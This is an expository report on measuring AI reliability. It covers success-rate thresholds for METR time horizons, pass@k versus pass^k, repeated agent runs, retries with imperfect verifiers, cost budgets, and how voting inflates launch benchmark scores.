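The results at 99% range from 2 seconds to 4 minutes for the same model. Curves fitted to the full set of tasks can disagree by even more than the logistic and Weibull columns do here. Ord gives an example in which the 99% horizon on the Weibull curve is a twentieth of the one on the logistic curve. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible in advance, although the logistic curve fits the data slightly better. METR found that the two curves did about equally well at predicting results on groups of tasks it had left out of the fit. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", which seems right.

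### The dispute over 50%

METR leads with the 50% horizon largely because it is the easiest to estimate. The logit of 50% is zero, so the slope drops out of the formula, but at higher thresholds a small error in the slope changes the estimate a lot. If the slope for Opus 4.5 were 0.50 instead of 0.41 and its 50% horizon stayed the same, its 80% horizon would rise from 27 minutes to 42 minutes, and its 99% horizon from 7 seconds to 30 seconds.

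According to METR, a 99% horizon would also require many very short tasks, which are hard to design and to time people on. The METR researcher says the main purpose of the original study was to find out how fast time horizons were growing over several years, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered less.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about language models, objected to METR's 50% threshold in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (2026). METR had just added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, and some commentators worried that the model had "broken" the graph by solving nearly everything on it. Marcus replied that this was true only at an "arbitrary" 50%, and that the same tasks left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and more at 95%. He considers reliability the main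 problem with generative AI, and argued that a graph that requires only 50% success "does not address reliable performance".

Marcus is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide to what someone can safely delegate. A METR researcher agrees, and says that some tasks need a success rate of 98% or more to be worth automating, especially when errors have serious consequences and are hard to spot. But calling the 50% threshold "arbitrary" is too strong, since it is the only point on the curve that doesn't depend directly on the slope.

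The 50% horizon's advantage in steadiness shrinks when a model is near the limit of the test. METR's set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. For a model like Mythos Preview, the 50% point lies where METR has few tasks, while the 80% point probably lies where it has many more. When METR tried a range of reasonable curves for Opus 4.6, which is also near the limit, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5, only somewhat less than the factor of 2 for the 80% horizon.

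When people ask for a higher threshold, METR usually replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are "very similar", so it expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. The published figures support the similarity between 50% and 80%. Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days and the 80% horizon every 204 days, a difference well within the margin of error. Marcus accepts that the 80% graph has the same general shape.

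The two trends are partly bound to agree, because both horizons come from the same fitted curves. If every model had the same slope, the 80% horizon would be a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon, so the two would double at the same rate. Some evidence suggests that slopes are steady. When METR compared ways of fitting the data, a logistic curve with one slope for all models gave the best predictions. Ord likewise reports that k has changed little as models have improved. This makes METR's expectation reasonable and suggests the odd result for Opus 4.5 is at least partly noise.

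METR's reply therefore addresses the worry that the 50% threshold creates an illusion of fast progress, but not how far the higher thresholds lag behind. At a doubling time of 207 days, an 80% horizon that is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon lags it by about 14 to 18 months. For 99%, the lag would be about three and a half years on the constant-hazard model, but nearly six and a half on the logistic curve for Opus 4.5. Even if both trends held perfectly, the two curves would give arrival dates about three years apart for a system that can do five-hour tasks 99% of the time.

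Similar trends at 50% and 80% also can't rule out a fixed rate of careless mistakes. One curve METR tried assumes that a model fails at least 1 in 200 attempts at any task, however easy. If that were true, models couldn't reach 99.9% success on even the shortest tasks, even if the 50% horizon kept doubling for years. Testing this would require many results on easy tasks, but METR mostly chooses tasks to be hard for current models.

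### The same choice in literacy surveys

Educational testers had a similar argument in the 1990s about how well American adults could read. In 1992 the US Department of Education surveyed 26,000 adults, scored them from 0 to 500 and sorted the scores into five levels. The designers used item response theory to estimate how the chance of completing each reading task rose with a person's score, then placed each task at the score where that chance was 80%. They called this percentage the response probability. METR similarly chooses a success rate at which to read off a time horizon.

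The US National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) gives the example of writing a short letter about an error on a credit card bill. With a response probability of 80%, the task was rated at 280 points, in Level 3. The rating fell to 264 at 67% and 246 at 50%, both in Level 2, although neither the task nor anyone's ability to do it had changed.

The choice also changed which levels people were placed in. In *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, Kolstad recalculated the boundaries between levels on the survey's prose scale, using response probabilities from 20% to 90%. The table shows three of his results.

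| Response probability | Boundary between Levels 1 and 2 | Adults in Level 1 (lowest) | Adults in Level 5 (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 225 points | 20% | 3% |
| 65% | 202 points | 13% | 12% |
| 50% | 183 points | 9% | 24% |

An adult who scored 210 was in Level 1 with an 80% threshold and in Level 2 with a 65% threshold. Moving from 80% to 65% shifted the level boundaries by 23 to 28 points, whereas the standard error of the national average was 0.7 points. The survey's precision was little help to readers who didn't know about the 80% rule, and the first report, which caused a public row over how many Americans could read properly, left it out. The government had meanwhile lowered the threshold on its tests for schoolchildren from 80% to 65%, so it was describing adults' reading by a stricter standard than children's.

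Kolstad thought the case for 80% was incomplete. The survey's designers wanted to be confident that people who counted as "able to do" a task had mastered it. He pointed out that this goal requires a figure well above 50% but could equally justify 70%, 75% or 85%. A high figure also means that many people who fall short of it can often do the task. He suggested that a claim about what people *can't* do might need a low response probability, such as 20%, and that 50% balances the two kinds of error.

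Under an 80% rule for "can" and a 20% rule for "can't", we would have to withhold judgement on whether Opus 4.5 can do tasks between 27 minutes and about 52 hours long. The lower figure is its 80% horizon, and the upper is its 20% horizon, which we can work out from its 50% horizon of 289 minutes. Because the logistic curve is symmetrical, the 20% horizon is as many doublings above 289 minutes as the 80% horizon is below. The resulting 52 hours is longer than any task METR has.

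When the Department of Education planned to report a new survey, it asked the National Research Council how to set the levels for the results. In 2004 a committee tried 50%, 67% and 80% with panels of judges, and each figure led to different boundaries between levels. The National Research Council reports that the panellists tended to dislike 50%, while the committee considered 80% too strict for the way people would use the results. The committee settled on 67%, which would give Opus 4.5 a time horizon of about an hour and a half. It acknowledged that people in the health field might want 80%, because patients need to understand their medical instructions.

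## One success, a single attempt, or success every time

An 80% threshold is unclear unless the tester says how many attempts it covers and how many must succeed. A system that solves a task 80% of the time has a 99% chance of solving it at least once in three attempts (pass@3), but only a 51% chance of solving it all three times (pass^3). It therefore clears an 80% threshold on pass@3, only just meets it on a single attempt, and fails it on pass^3.

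### Where the two measures come from

Pass@k began in code generation, where a model can write many versions of a program. Unit tests (short programs that check whether code behaves correctly) can identify a version that works, so a programmer may need only one success in k attempts. Milletarì and Kundu credit Chen and colleagues (2021) with the standard way of estimating pass@k.

Customer service is different because a customer who wants a refund won't wait through eight attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k for this kind of work in *τ-bench*, a benchmark with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 set at an airline. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has to follow the company's rules while it looks up and changes records in a database. The customer has the same instructions in every run of a task, but the conversation varies. An attempt succeeds if the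 database ends in the one correct state and the agent's replies contain the required information. This criterion is slightly lenient, since an agent could break the rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm and still pass.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, one of the strongest models of the time, had a pass@1 of about 61% on the shop tasks and 35% on the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was only about 25%. These results are dated but still useful for checking the arithmetic below.

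### Estimating both from the same attempts

Suppose a tester makes n attempts at a task and c of them succeed. Let C(n, k) be the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The pass^k formula gives the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain only successes. The pass@k formula gives 1 minus the share that contain only failures. The tester then averages each result over all the tasks. Both formulas reduce to c/n when k is 1. The value of k cannot be larger than n.

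If a system succeeds in three of five attempts at a task and k is 2, there are ten possible pairs of attempts. Three of the pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. One pair consists of two failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%.

Some testers take a shortcut and raise c/n to the power k. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) defines pass^k this way. In its example, an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time has a 34.3% chance of handling three requests in a row. That is correct if 70% is the agent's true success probability, but if the 70% comes from seven successes in ten attempts, the formula above gives 29.2%. The shortcut overestimates on average, because a lucky set of attempts raises the figure more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

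The proper estimator is right on average, but it can be far off in a single test when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents in simulated conversations, gives an example of eight successes in ten attempts. Pass@8 is 100%, because there are only two failures, and pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But an agent with a true success probability of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row about 17% of the time. Ten attempts by that agent can only produce a pass^8 estimate of 100% (if all ten succeed), 20% (if nine do), 2.2% (if eight do) or zero. These estimates average about 17% over many tests. A tester therefore needs many more than ten attempts per task to get a usable pass^8.

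### Why pass@1 doesn't determine the other two

The earlier example of two systems with the same 50% average shows how far apart the other two measures can be.

| System | pass@1 | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: always solves half the tasks | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B: solves every task half the time | 50% | 97% | 3% |

Someone who knows only that pass@1 is 50% could guess pass^5 by raising 0.5 to the fifth power. The answer, 3%, is right for system B but 47 percentage points too low for system A.

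The error always goes in the same direction. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), a paper on the mathematics of agent reliability, shows that when the success probability varies, pass^k is at least as high as the average raised to the power k. Similarly, pass@k is at most 1 − (1 − average)^k. For two attempts the difference has a simple form:

pass^2 = average² + variance of the success probability across tasks

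For system A this gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. For system B the variance is zero, so pass^2 is 0.25.

The error can be large. On the shop tasks, raising GPT-4o's 61% to the eighth power gives 2%, less than a tenth of its measured pass^8. The model's successes, like those of the office agent on ServiceNow, were concentrated in some tasks.

The average raised to the power k is the chance of succeeding on k different requests drawn at random from a large benchmark. If five customers each bring one such request, both systems have only a 3% chance of handling all five, because each request has an even chance of being one that system A can't do. Pass^5 measures success on the same request repeated five times, so it suits a company that runs one job every night. A company whose customers all want different things may care more about the average raised to the fifth power.

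### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built around pass^k. The researchers gave 18 models questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, or what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. The exam has 544 prompts, some with images and some with only text, in 20 categories that include basic arithmetic and following strict formatting instructions.

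Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that the prompts form 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The models answered each prompt six times, without web search or the ability to run code. The strict measure, family pass^4, credits a model with a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly in all four attempts, a total of 16 correct answers. Faisal describes the lenient measure, family pass@4, as solving the family at least once.

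A single wrong answer can lower the score sharply under the strict measure. Suppose a model answers each of the four prompts in a family six times and gets 23 of the 24 answers right. If the scoring applies the pass^k estimator with k = 4 to each prompt and multiplies the four results, the prompt with the wrong answer scores C(5, 4) / C(6, 4), or one third. The other three prompts score 1, so the whole family scores 33%, although 96% of the answers were right.

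The five best models had a pass@1 of 96% to 98% and a family pass@4 of 100%, but their family pass^4 averaged only 85.8%. All five would meet a 95% threshold on either of the first two measures and miss it on the third. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with a pass@1 of 97.8% and a family pass^4 of 92.4%. Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% on family pass^4, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%.

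Astra's mistakes were concentrated in a few families. If each answer had independently had a 97.8% chance of being right, Astra would have got all 16 answers right in only 70% of families. Across all the models, 73% of wrong answers were in visual perception. Faisal reports that 31% of wrong answers came from misjudging positions, directions or paths in an image, and 23% from miscounting objects. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before answering helped much less with images than with text and symbols. The overall scores therefore probably understate the models' reliability on simple text questions and overstate it on tasks that depend on reading images.

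The exam's designers kept a seed question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They ran the models, two Gemini models, two Claude models and GPT-5.5, in May and June 2026. Reviewers also had to agree that a failure would look absurd. This process excluded questions that the models always answered correctly, so 85.8% presumably understates how reliably the best models handle easy questions in general.

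A question could qualify even if models rarely failed it. If each of the five models had a 5% chance of getting a question wrong on each attempt, there would be a 64% chance of at least one error in the 20 attempts. The filter also widened the gap between family pass@4 and family pass^4, because it removed questions on which the two measures would have agreed. It may also have affected the ranking. Four of the five models came from Google and Anthropic, so the exam may include more of the weaknesses that those companies' newer models have inherited. The size of any such effect is unclear, and Google at least had no obvious reason to favour a competitor.

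Each seed question went to four human raters, and at least three had to answer it correctly. Faisal gives their average accuracy as 90.8% on a single attempt, which is lower than the best models' pass@1. The raters' figure can't be compared with family pass^4, which requires 16 correct answers.

### Repeated runs of agents

Each question in Humanity's First Exam needs only one reply, whereas an agent that operates a computer takes many steps and can go wrong at any of them. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of running agents repeatedly on the original OSWorld. An agent that combined GPT-5 with software called Agent S3 attempted each task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times, so it solved roughly 42% on some attempts and not others.

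They also tested three models with three attempts per task, first with the original instructions and then with clearer ones:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@1 cubed | pass^3 | pass^3, clearer instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with Agent S3 | 57.6% | 19.1% | 45.4% | 57.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% | 34.6% | 61.2% | 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% | 13.1% | 35.7% | 38.2% |

Cubing the average would have understated every model's consistency by a wide margin.

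Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness in how three smaller models pick their words, to test whether it caused the inconsistency. The results were mixed. Pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for one model and from 15.2% to 20.5% for another, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for the third. All three still did worse on pass^3 than on a single attempt. Cosmetic changes to the computer environment can matter too. When the researchers made such changes between runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%.

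Vague instructions were a more consistent cause. With clearer ones, GPT-5's pass^3 rose to the level of its earlier pass@1. The researchers also counted how many tasks changed status, because an average can hide tasks that got worse, and found a net gain of 48 tasks that GPT-5 solved every time. However, they used the benchmark's marking scripts to rewrite the instructions, so some of the apparent inconsistency was a mismatch between what the instructions asked for and what the scripts accepted.

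A stronger model can be much more consistent without solving many new tasks. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) tested ways of using language models to find the root cause of a fault, with three runs per case. Replacing a weaker model, Luna, with a stronger one, Sol, raised pass@3, the share of cases solved at least once, by only 2 to 7 percentage points, depending on the method. But the share solved in only some runs fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. The share solved in all three runs must therefore have risen by at least 26 points, and most of that improvement does not show up in pass@3.

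*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* finds, across 15 models and two benchmarks, that recent gains in capability have brought only small improvements in reliability. Its broader definition of reliability also includes whether an agent can handle reworded instructions and predict when it is likely to fail. The comparison of Luna and Sol shows a large gain in consistency, but it involves only two models and one kind of work, so it is compatible with slow progress overall.

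Many published results contain too little information to check either finding. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that many papers report only pass@1, too often from a single run, and rarely say how many runs they used. A single run can easily mislead. With Luna, three runs of the coding agent Codex solved 62%, 69% and 76% of the root-cause cases, while three runs of a rival agent solved between 66% and 71%, so either agent could have come out ahead if each had run only once.

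### Choosing k

One objection to pass^k is that k is arbitrary. Yao and colleagues reported results up to k = 8, Kelly and colleagues used 4, and Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues used both 3 and 10. A system with a 95% chance of success on every task has a pass^k of 81% for k = 4, 66% for k = 8 and 44% for k = 16. The same system could therefore look dependable if its developer chose a small k or useless if a critic chose a large one.

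The choice of criterion can also reverse a ranking. Suppose system A always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the rest, while system B has an independent 80% chance of success on each attempt at any task. On a single attempt, B leads by 80% to 50%. If all k attempts must succeed, B still leads at k = 3, by 51% to 50%, but trails at k = 4, by 41% to 50%. B's score keeps falling as k grows, while A's stays at 50%.

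*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures consistency without using k. It calculates (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the observed success rate, and averages the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task with an even split scores 0. An agent that fails every attempt at every task therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure is only informative alongside a success rate. The score also depends on the number of runs. With five runs per task, system B would score about 0.2 on average, although its true consistency is zero, because chance moves the observed success rates away from 50%.

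The objection is strongest when nobody knows how people will use the system. A particular job often suggests a natural value of k. A company that runs the same payroll job every month and wants a year without a failure should use k = 12. An agent with a 95% chance of success each month would get through the year only 54% of the time. To have a 90% chance of a year without a failure, it would need about a 99.1% chance of success each month. If the use isn't known in advance, testers can publish the number of attempts and successes for every task, so readers can calculate pass@k and pass^k for any k up to the number of attempts.

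## Budgets, retries and the software around the model

An agent that fails half its attempts may still be dependable if it can detect a failure and try again. Programmers work this way when they run tests, see them fail and change the code. A tester can fairly count retries as part of the system if the system or its user can detect the failure without seeing the answer key, the failed attempt can be reversed, and someone will pay for another attempt.

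A program that fails its unit tests usually meets the first two conditions. An agent that refunds the wrong customer may notice the mistake but can't always get the money back. An incorrect summary of a contract is easy to replace, but the reader may never find out that it's wrong.

*Self-Designed Evaluators and Warm Memory for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a built-in retry. Automated judges score each attempt by inspecting the state it left the environment in. If the first attempt fails and budget remains, the agent tries once more, and the system submits the higher-scoring attempt. A tester can treat this as one attempt by a larger system, because the system submits only one result. If the benchmark's own grader had decided when to retry, the score would be a pass@2.

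### Finding the right answer among the samples

Repeated attempts help only if at least one is correct and the system picks a correct one to submit. The chance that a correct one exists is pass@k, which researchers also call coverage. We will call it sampling coverage, since "coverage" can also mean the share of tasks a system attempts. *When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (2026) argues for measuring it separately from selection. The two combine as follows:

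accuracy of the submitted answer = sampling coverage × chance of picking a correct answer when there is one

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues showed that sampling coverage keeps growing as a model produces more samples, often over several orders of magnitude. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, uses their data to show that users may see little of that growth. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the small model Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a sampling coverage of 98%, but the accuracy of a majority vote, which submits the most common answer, stayed near 43%. So on roughly 55% of the problems, the model produced a right answer that the vote did not select.

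Extra tries also helped less than the model's average success rate of 27% would suggest. If the model had a 27% chance of solving every problem on each try, ten tries would solve about 96% of the problems at least once. The measured solve rates give 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

Selection can work much better than this. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, eight times on each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. A single attempt solved 67.0% of the tasks, and at least one of the eight attempts succeeded on 79.0%. AI critics that never saw the hidden tests picked one repair per task, and the picked repairs passed on 76.4% of tasks. The critics therefore picked a passing repair for about 97% of the tasks that had one. Most of the failures were on tasks that none of the eight attempts had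 solved.

Even so, the agent with the built-in retry had more to gain from better selection than from better attempts. Eight samples is also a small number, and a selector has more wrong answers to reject as the number grows.

### The price of a retry

A verifier is a test, program or person able to tell a correct result from a wrong one. Suppose it never makes a mistake, and each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The first attempt costs c, and with probability 1 − p the system is back where it started. The expected cost E is therefore

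E = c + (1 − p) × E

which gives E = c/p. The expected number of attempts is 1/p. A system that succeeds 20% of the time at $2 an attempt needs five attempts on average and costs $10 per success. If each check costs v, the figure becomes (c + v)/p.

Capping the number of attempts lowers the chance of success but leaves the average cost per success at c/p, where c is the cost of each attempt and p is its chance of success. *AutoDataBench* (2026), which tests agents on writing training tasks for other models, found a similar pattern. Rejected tasks used up budget too, and a larger budget produced more usable tasks at roughly the same cost each.

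An average success rate can understate how many attempts a system needs. If a system has a 90% chance of success on half its tasks and a 10% chance on the other half, it needs an average of 5.6 attempts per task (the mean of 1.1 and 10), rather than the two implied by its 50% average. If it has no chance on some tasks, it will retry them forever unless someone caps the number of attempts.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

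Real verifiers accept some wrong results, as when a test suite covers too little of the feature that a programmer was asked to add. Iyengar gives an exact formula for the effect. Let τ be the chance that the verifier accepts a correct result, and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. An attempt is both correct and accepted with probability a = τp. It is accepted, rightly or wrongly, with probability s = τp + f(1 − p). If the system may make up to N attempts and submits the first one accepted, its chance of submitting a correct result is

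S_N = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second factor approaches 1 as N grows, so the success rate cannot exceed a/s, the share of accepted results that are correct. The table shows this for a system with p = 20% and a verifier that accepts every correct result.

| Attempts allowed | Verifier accepts no wrong results | Verifier accepts 5% of wrong results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 62% |
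| 10 | 89% | 78% |
| 20 | 99% | 83% |
| No limit | 100% | 83% |

With the imperfect verifier, the system can meet an 80% threshold but not a 90% one, however much its owner spends. To reach 99%, the verifier would have to accept at most about one in 400 wrong results. Harder tasks lower the ceiling further, and if p is 5%, the same verifier limits the system to 51%.

Retries also turn visible failures into hidden ones. In the example, the chance of ending with a wrong result that the verifier accepts rises from 4% with a single attempt to about 17% with up to 20 attempts. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that the best number of attempts was often below ten once they counted the harm from false positives. They concluded from two programming benchmarks with limited tests that no amount of resampling would let a weak model match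 the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one.

Adding checkers may not help, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. A majority vote among judges lowers the ceiling if it raises the ratio of false acceptances to true ones. This happened on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

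### What $300 buys on an open maths problem

Computer proof checking is about as close to a perfect verifier as anyone has. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) describes a benchmark that Epoch AI released in September 2026. It contains 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step. It gets one attempt per conjecture, which ends when it finds a verified answer, spends $300 or works for 72 hours. Within those limits it can try and discard any number of ideas, so a single attempt may contain many retries.

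GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, at a cost of $218 and $247. Four other models solved none. Epoch AI also ran Astra again with larger budgets and different set-ups. Across all attempts, Astra solved 5 problems, at a total cost of more than $220,000. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) stresses that Astra's score is still 3%, because the extra attempts had different budgets and some problems got more tries than others.

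Astra's success rate on repeated attempts varied widely between problems. It solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, always for less than $300. It solved the other three in only some attempts, at costs from $363 to $1,384. Another 172 attempts on 56 of the remaining problems all failed.

Adamczewski and Bloom divide $300 by 3% to get an expected cost of roughly $10,000 per solution. This is the c/p formula with p averaged over the whole list, so it gives the expected cost of solving some problem on the list, not a particular one. Solving problem 74 would have cost about $159 on average, but someone trying to solve one of the 63 unsolved problems might have spent any amount without getting a solution.

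Even a budget in dollars can be enforced wrongly if the software uses the wrong prices. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software used those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which turned out to be about half of Astra's. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated the costs and threw out a disproof of problem 1 that had cost $405. Without that correction, Astra would have scored 3 out of 68. Astra may also have paced its work badly, because its budget tool showed about $160 spent when it had really spent $300.

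Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's web page, lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by October 29. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its official runs, which all had the same budget.

### METR's expenditure horizon

A buyer can't infer from a pass mark at $300 what $100 or $3,000 would achieve. For problems where progress is a matter of degree, METR (2026) proposes plotting improvement against money spent, once for people and once for an AI agent. Agents have tended to make quick gains and then level off, while people keep improving. The budget at which the two curves cross is called the expenditure horizon, and the agent is the better buy only below it.

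METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that people need about 16 hours to speed up training by 1%. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each for computing and model fees.

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had horizons of $0, because their apparent gains vanished when METR re-ran their solutions. GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 and Claude Opus 4.8 reached $3,300. Spending $3,300 on either Claude Opus 4.8 or people would produce a speed-up of about 1.3%. Running the agent again wouldn't necessarily double the gain. METR suggests that agents run out of improvements because they can find only certain kinds.

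The horizon depends heavily on the estimate of human cost. If people could achieve a 1% speed-up for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, slightly below GPT-5.5's $160. At $10,000 per 1%, it would rise to $14,400, more than METR spent on any run. Some of the gains also had little practical use. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes accounting for about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* adds that METR didn't test the newest models available at the time.

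If an agent beats people at every budget, the curves never cross and the measure stops working. Some kinds of research may already be close to that point. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts chose experiments for eight AI research tasks, and a separate agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing as the best experts to reach the same results, at about a thirtieth of the experts' average cost per run.

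METR acknowledges that its older measure, the time horizon, doesn't fully specify a budget. Redwood Research's analysis of METR's data suggests that the budget has little effect on the trend. Time horizons kept doubling about every three months even when AI spending was capped at 1/32 of what a person would cost. A cap could still lower a particular model's time horizon.

### Time, turns and tokens

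Agent benchmarks set very different limits, often in units that are hard to convert. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of open problems with a limit in tokens, the chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports 153 runs on a version of the NanoGPT contest, some lasting eight days. According to the same report, OpenAI has tested models on NanoGPT with a single processor for less than a day.

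| Test | Limit for each attempt | Attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | $300 and 72 hours | 1 |
| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 1 million output tokens | 4 |
| TasteVal | 40 processor-hours and 120 hours in all; no token limit | 6 |
| Prime Intellect's NanoGPT runs | Up to 8 days on 8 processors | Several |

Loosening a limit doesn't always help. *AutoPILOT* (2026) tested agents on video games with limits on time, steps and calls to the model. With the paper's own harness (the software through which a model sees its surroundings, uses tools and manages its context), relaxing one limit at a time helped little, but relaxing all three together improved results. With a rival harness, allowing more calls helped, but allowing more time or steps did not. Raising Claude Opus 5.5's effort setting roughly doubled the output of each call and increased its wins from 64 of 120 games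 (53%) to 83 (69%), so whether it passed a 60% threshold would depend on the setting.

The way a system divides its budget can also change the result. *Infrathon* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 equal amounts of processor time to speed up AI software, either in one long run or in several short ones with the best result kept. The long run won nine of twelve comparisons, but short runs were competitive on the smallest components. In *RSI Arena* (2026), agents had up to 1,000 processor-hours to train a model, but those that used more didn't produce models that people liked better. Gemini 3.8 Flash used 19 processor-hours and beat two agents that used about 1,000 each. Testers should therefore publish how much of its budget a system used, as well as the limit.

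A model can also be tuned to a particular harness. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-Horizon Work Agents* (2026) trained one copy of a model on records from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and another on records from a rival harness, OpenClaw. On Agents' Last Exam, run through Claude Code, the Claude Code copy scored 24.2 and the OpenClaw copy scored 16.1. On a different benchmark, run through OpenClaw, the OpenClaw copy led by 6.2 points. Harnesses have also made scores harder to interpret on ARC-AGI-3, a test that uses unfamiliar games.

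### What a budget clause must state

A level definition that includes a success rate also needs a budget clause, which should cover six things:

- Money: the most a system may spend on each task, which costs count towards it, and whose prices apply on what date.
- Time: the limit in hours, and whether waiting for tools or experiments counts.
- Tokens: any limit on the model's output, and the effort setting.
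- Attempts: how many the system may make, whether it keeps what it learned from earlier ones, and how many results it may submit.
- Harness: the name and version of the software, and the tools it provides.
- Verification: who or what checks results before submission, what that checker can see, and who marks the submitted result.

A clause for a programming agent might read: "The agent submits one repair per task. It may spend up to $20 at list prices on the day of the test and work for up to four hours, with no separate token limit. It may make any number of tries within those limits. It uses version 2.1 of the named harness at high effort. It can run the project's public tests, and an independent tester marks the submitted repair with hidden tests."

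## Disputed scores in model launches

Companies usually launch a model with a table comparing its scores with its rivals'. Critics have disputed some of these tables because one score came from a single answer per question and another from dozens, or because the models ran in different harnesses. They mostly accepted the scores themselves but objected to the comparisons.

### How voting and selection raise a score

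A company can raise a headline score without changing the model by generating several answers and submitting one. In a majority vote (cons@k, where k is the number of answers), the system submits the most common answer. In best-of-n, a scoring method picks one of n answers. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes Anthropic as saying that its researchers had experimented with both, using a second language model or a learned scoring function to pick the answer in best-of-n.

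Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions and each answer has an independent probability p of being right. A vote among three answers is right if at least two of them are, which has the probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At p = 60% this gives 64.8%, so voting helps. At 40% it gives 35.2%, so voting makes the model worse. More votes exaggerate both effects:

| One answer | Vote among 3 | Vote among 64 | pass@3 |
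|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | about 95% | 93.6% |
| 40% | 35.2% | about 5% | 78.4% |

On a benchmark with equal numbers of these two kinds of question, voting would leave the average at exactly 50%. Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because the wrong answers tend to differ. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, a vote among 64 answers will almost always be right.

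Both methods differ from pass@k because the system has to submit one answer without access to the answer key. Its score can't exceed pass@k on the same set of answers and is often much lower. CodeMonkeys, a program-repair system from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, produced at least one correct repair for 69.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, but the repairs it selected solved only 57.4%.

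### Two early cases

In December 2023 Google launched Gemini Ultra with a headline score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, that drew on 32 sampled answers per question. Google compared it with a GPT-4 score from a "5-shot" prompt, which shows the model five solved examples before asking the question. Both the prompt and the number of samples differed, so readers couldn't tell from the two scores how much of the difference came from the model.

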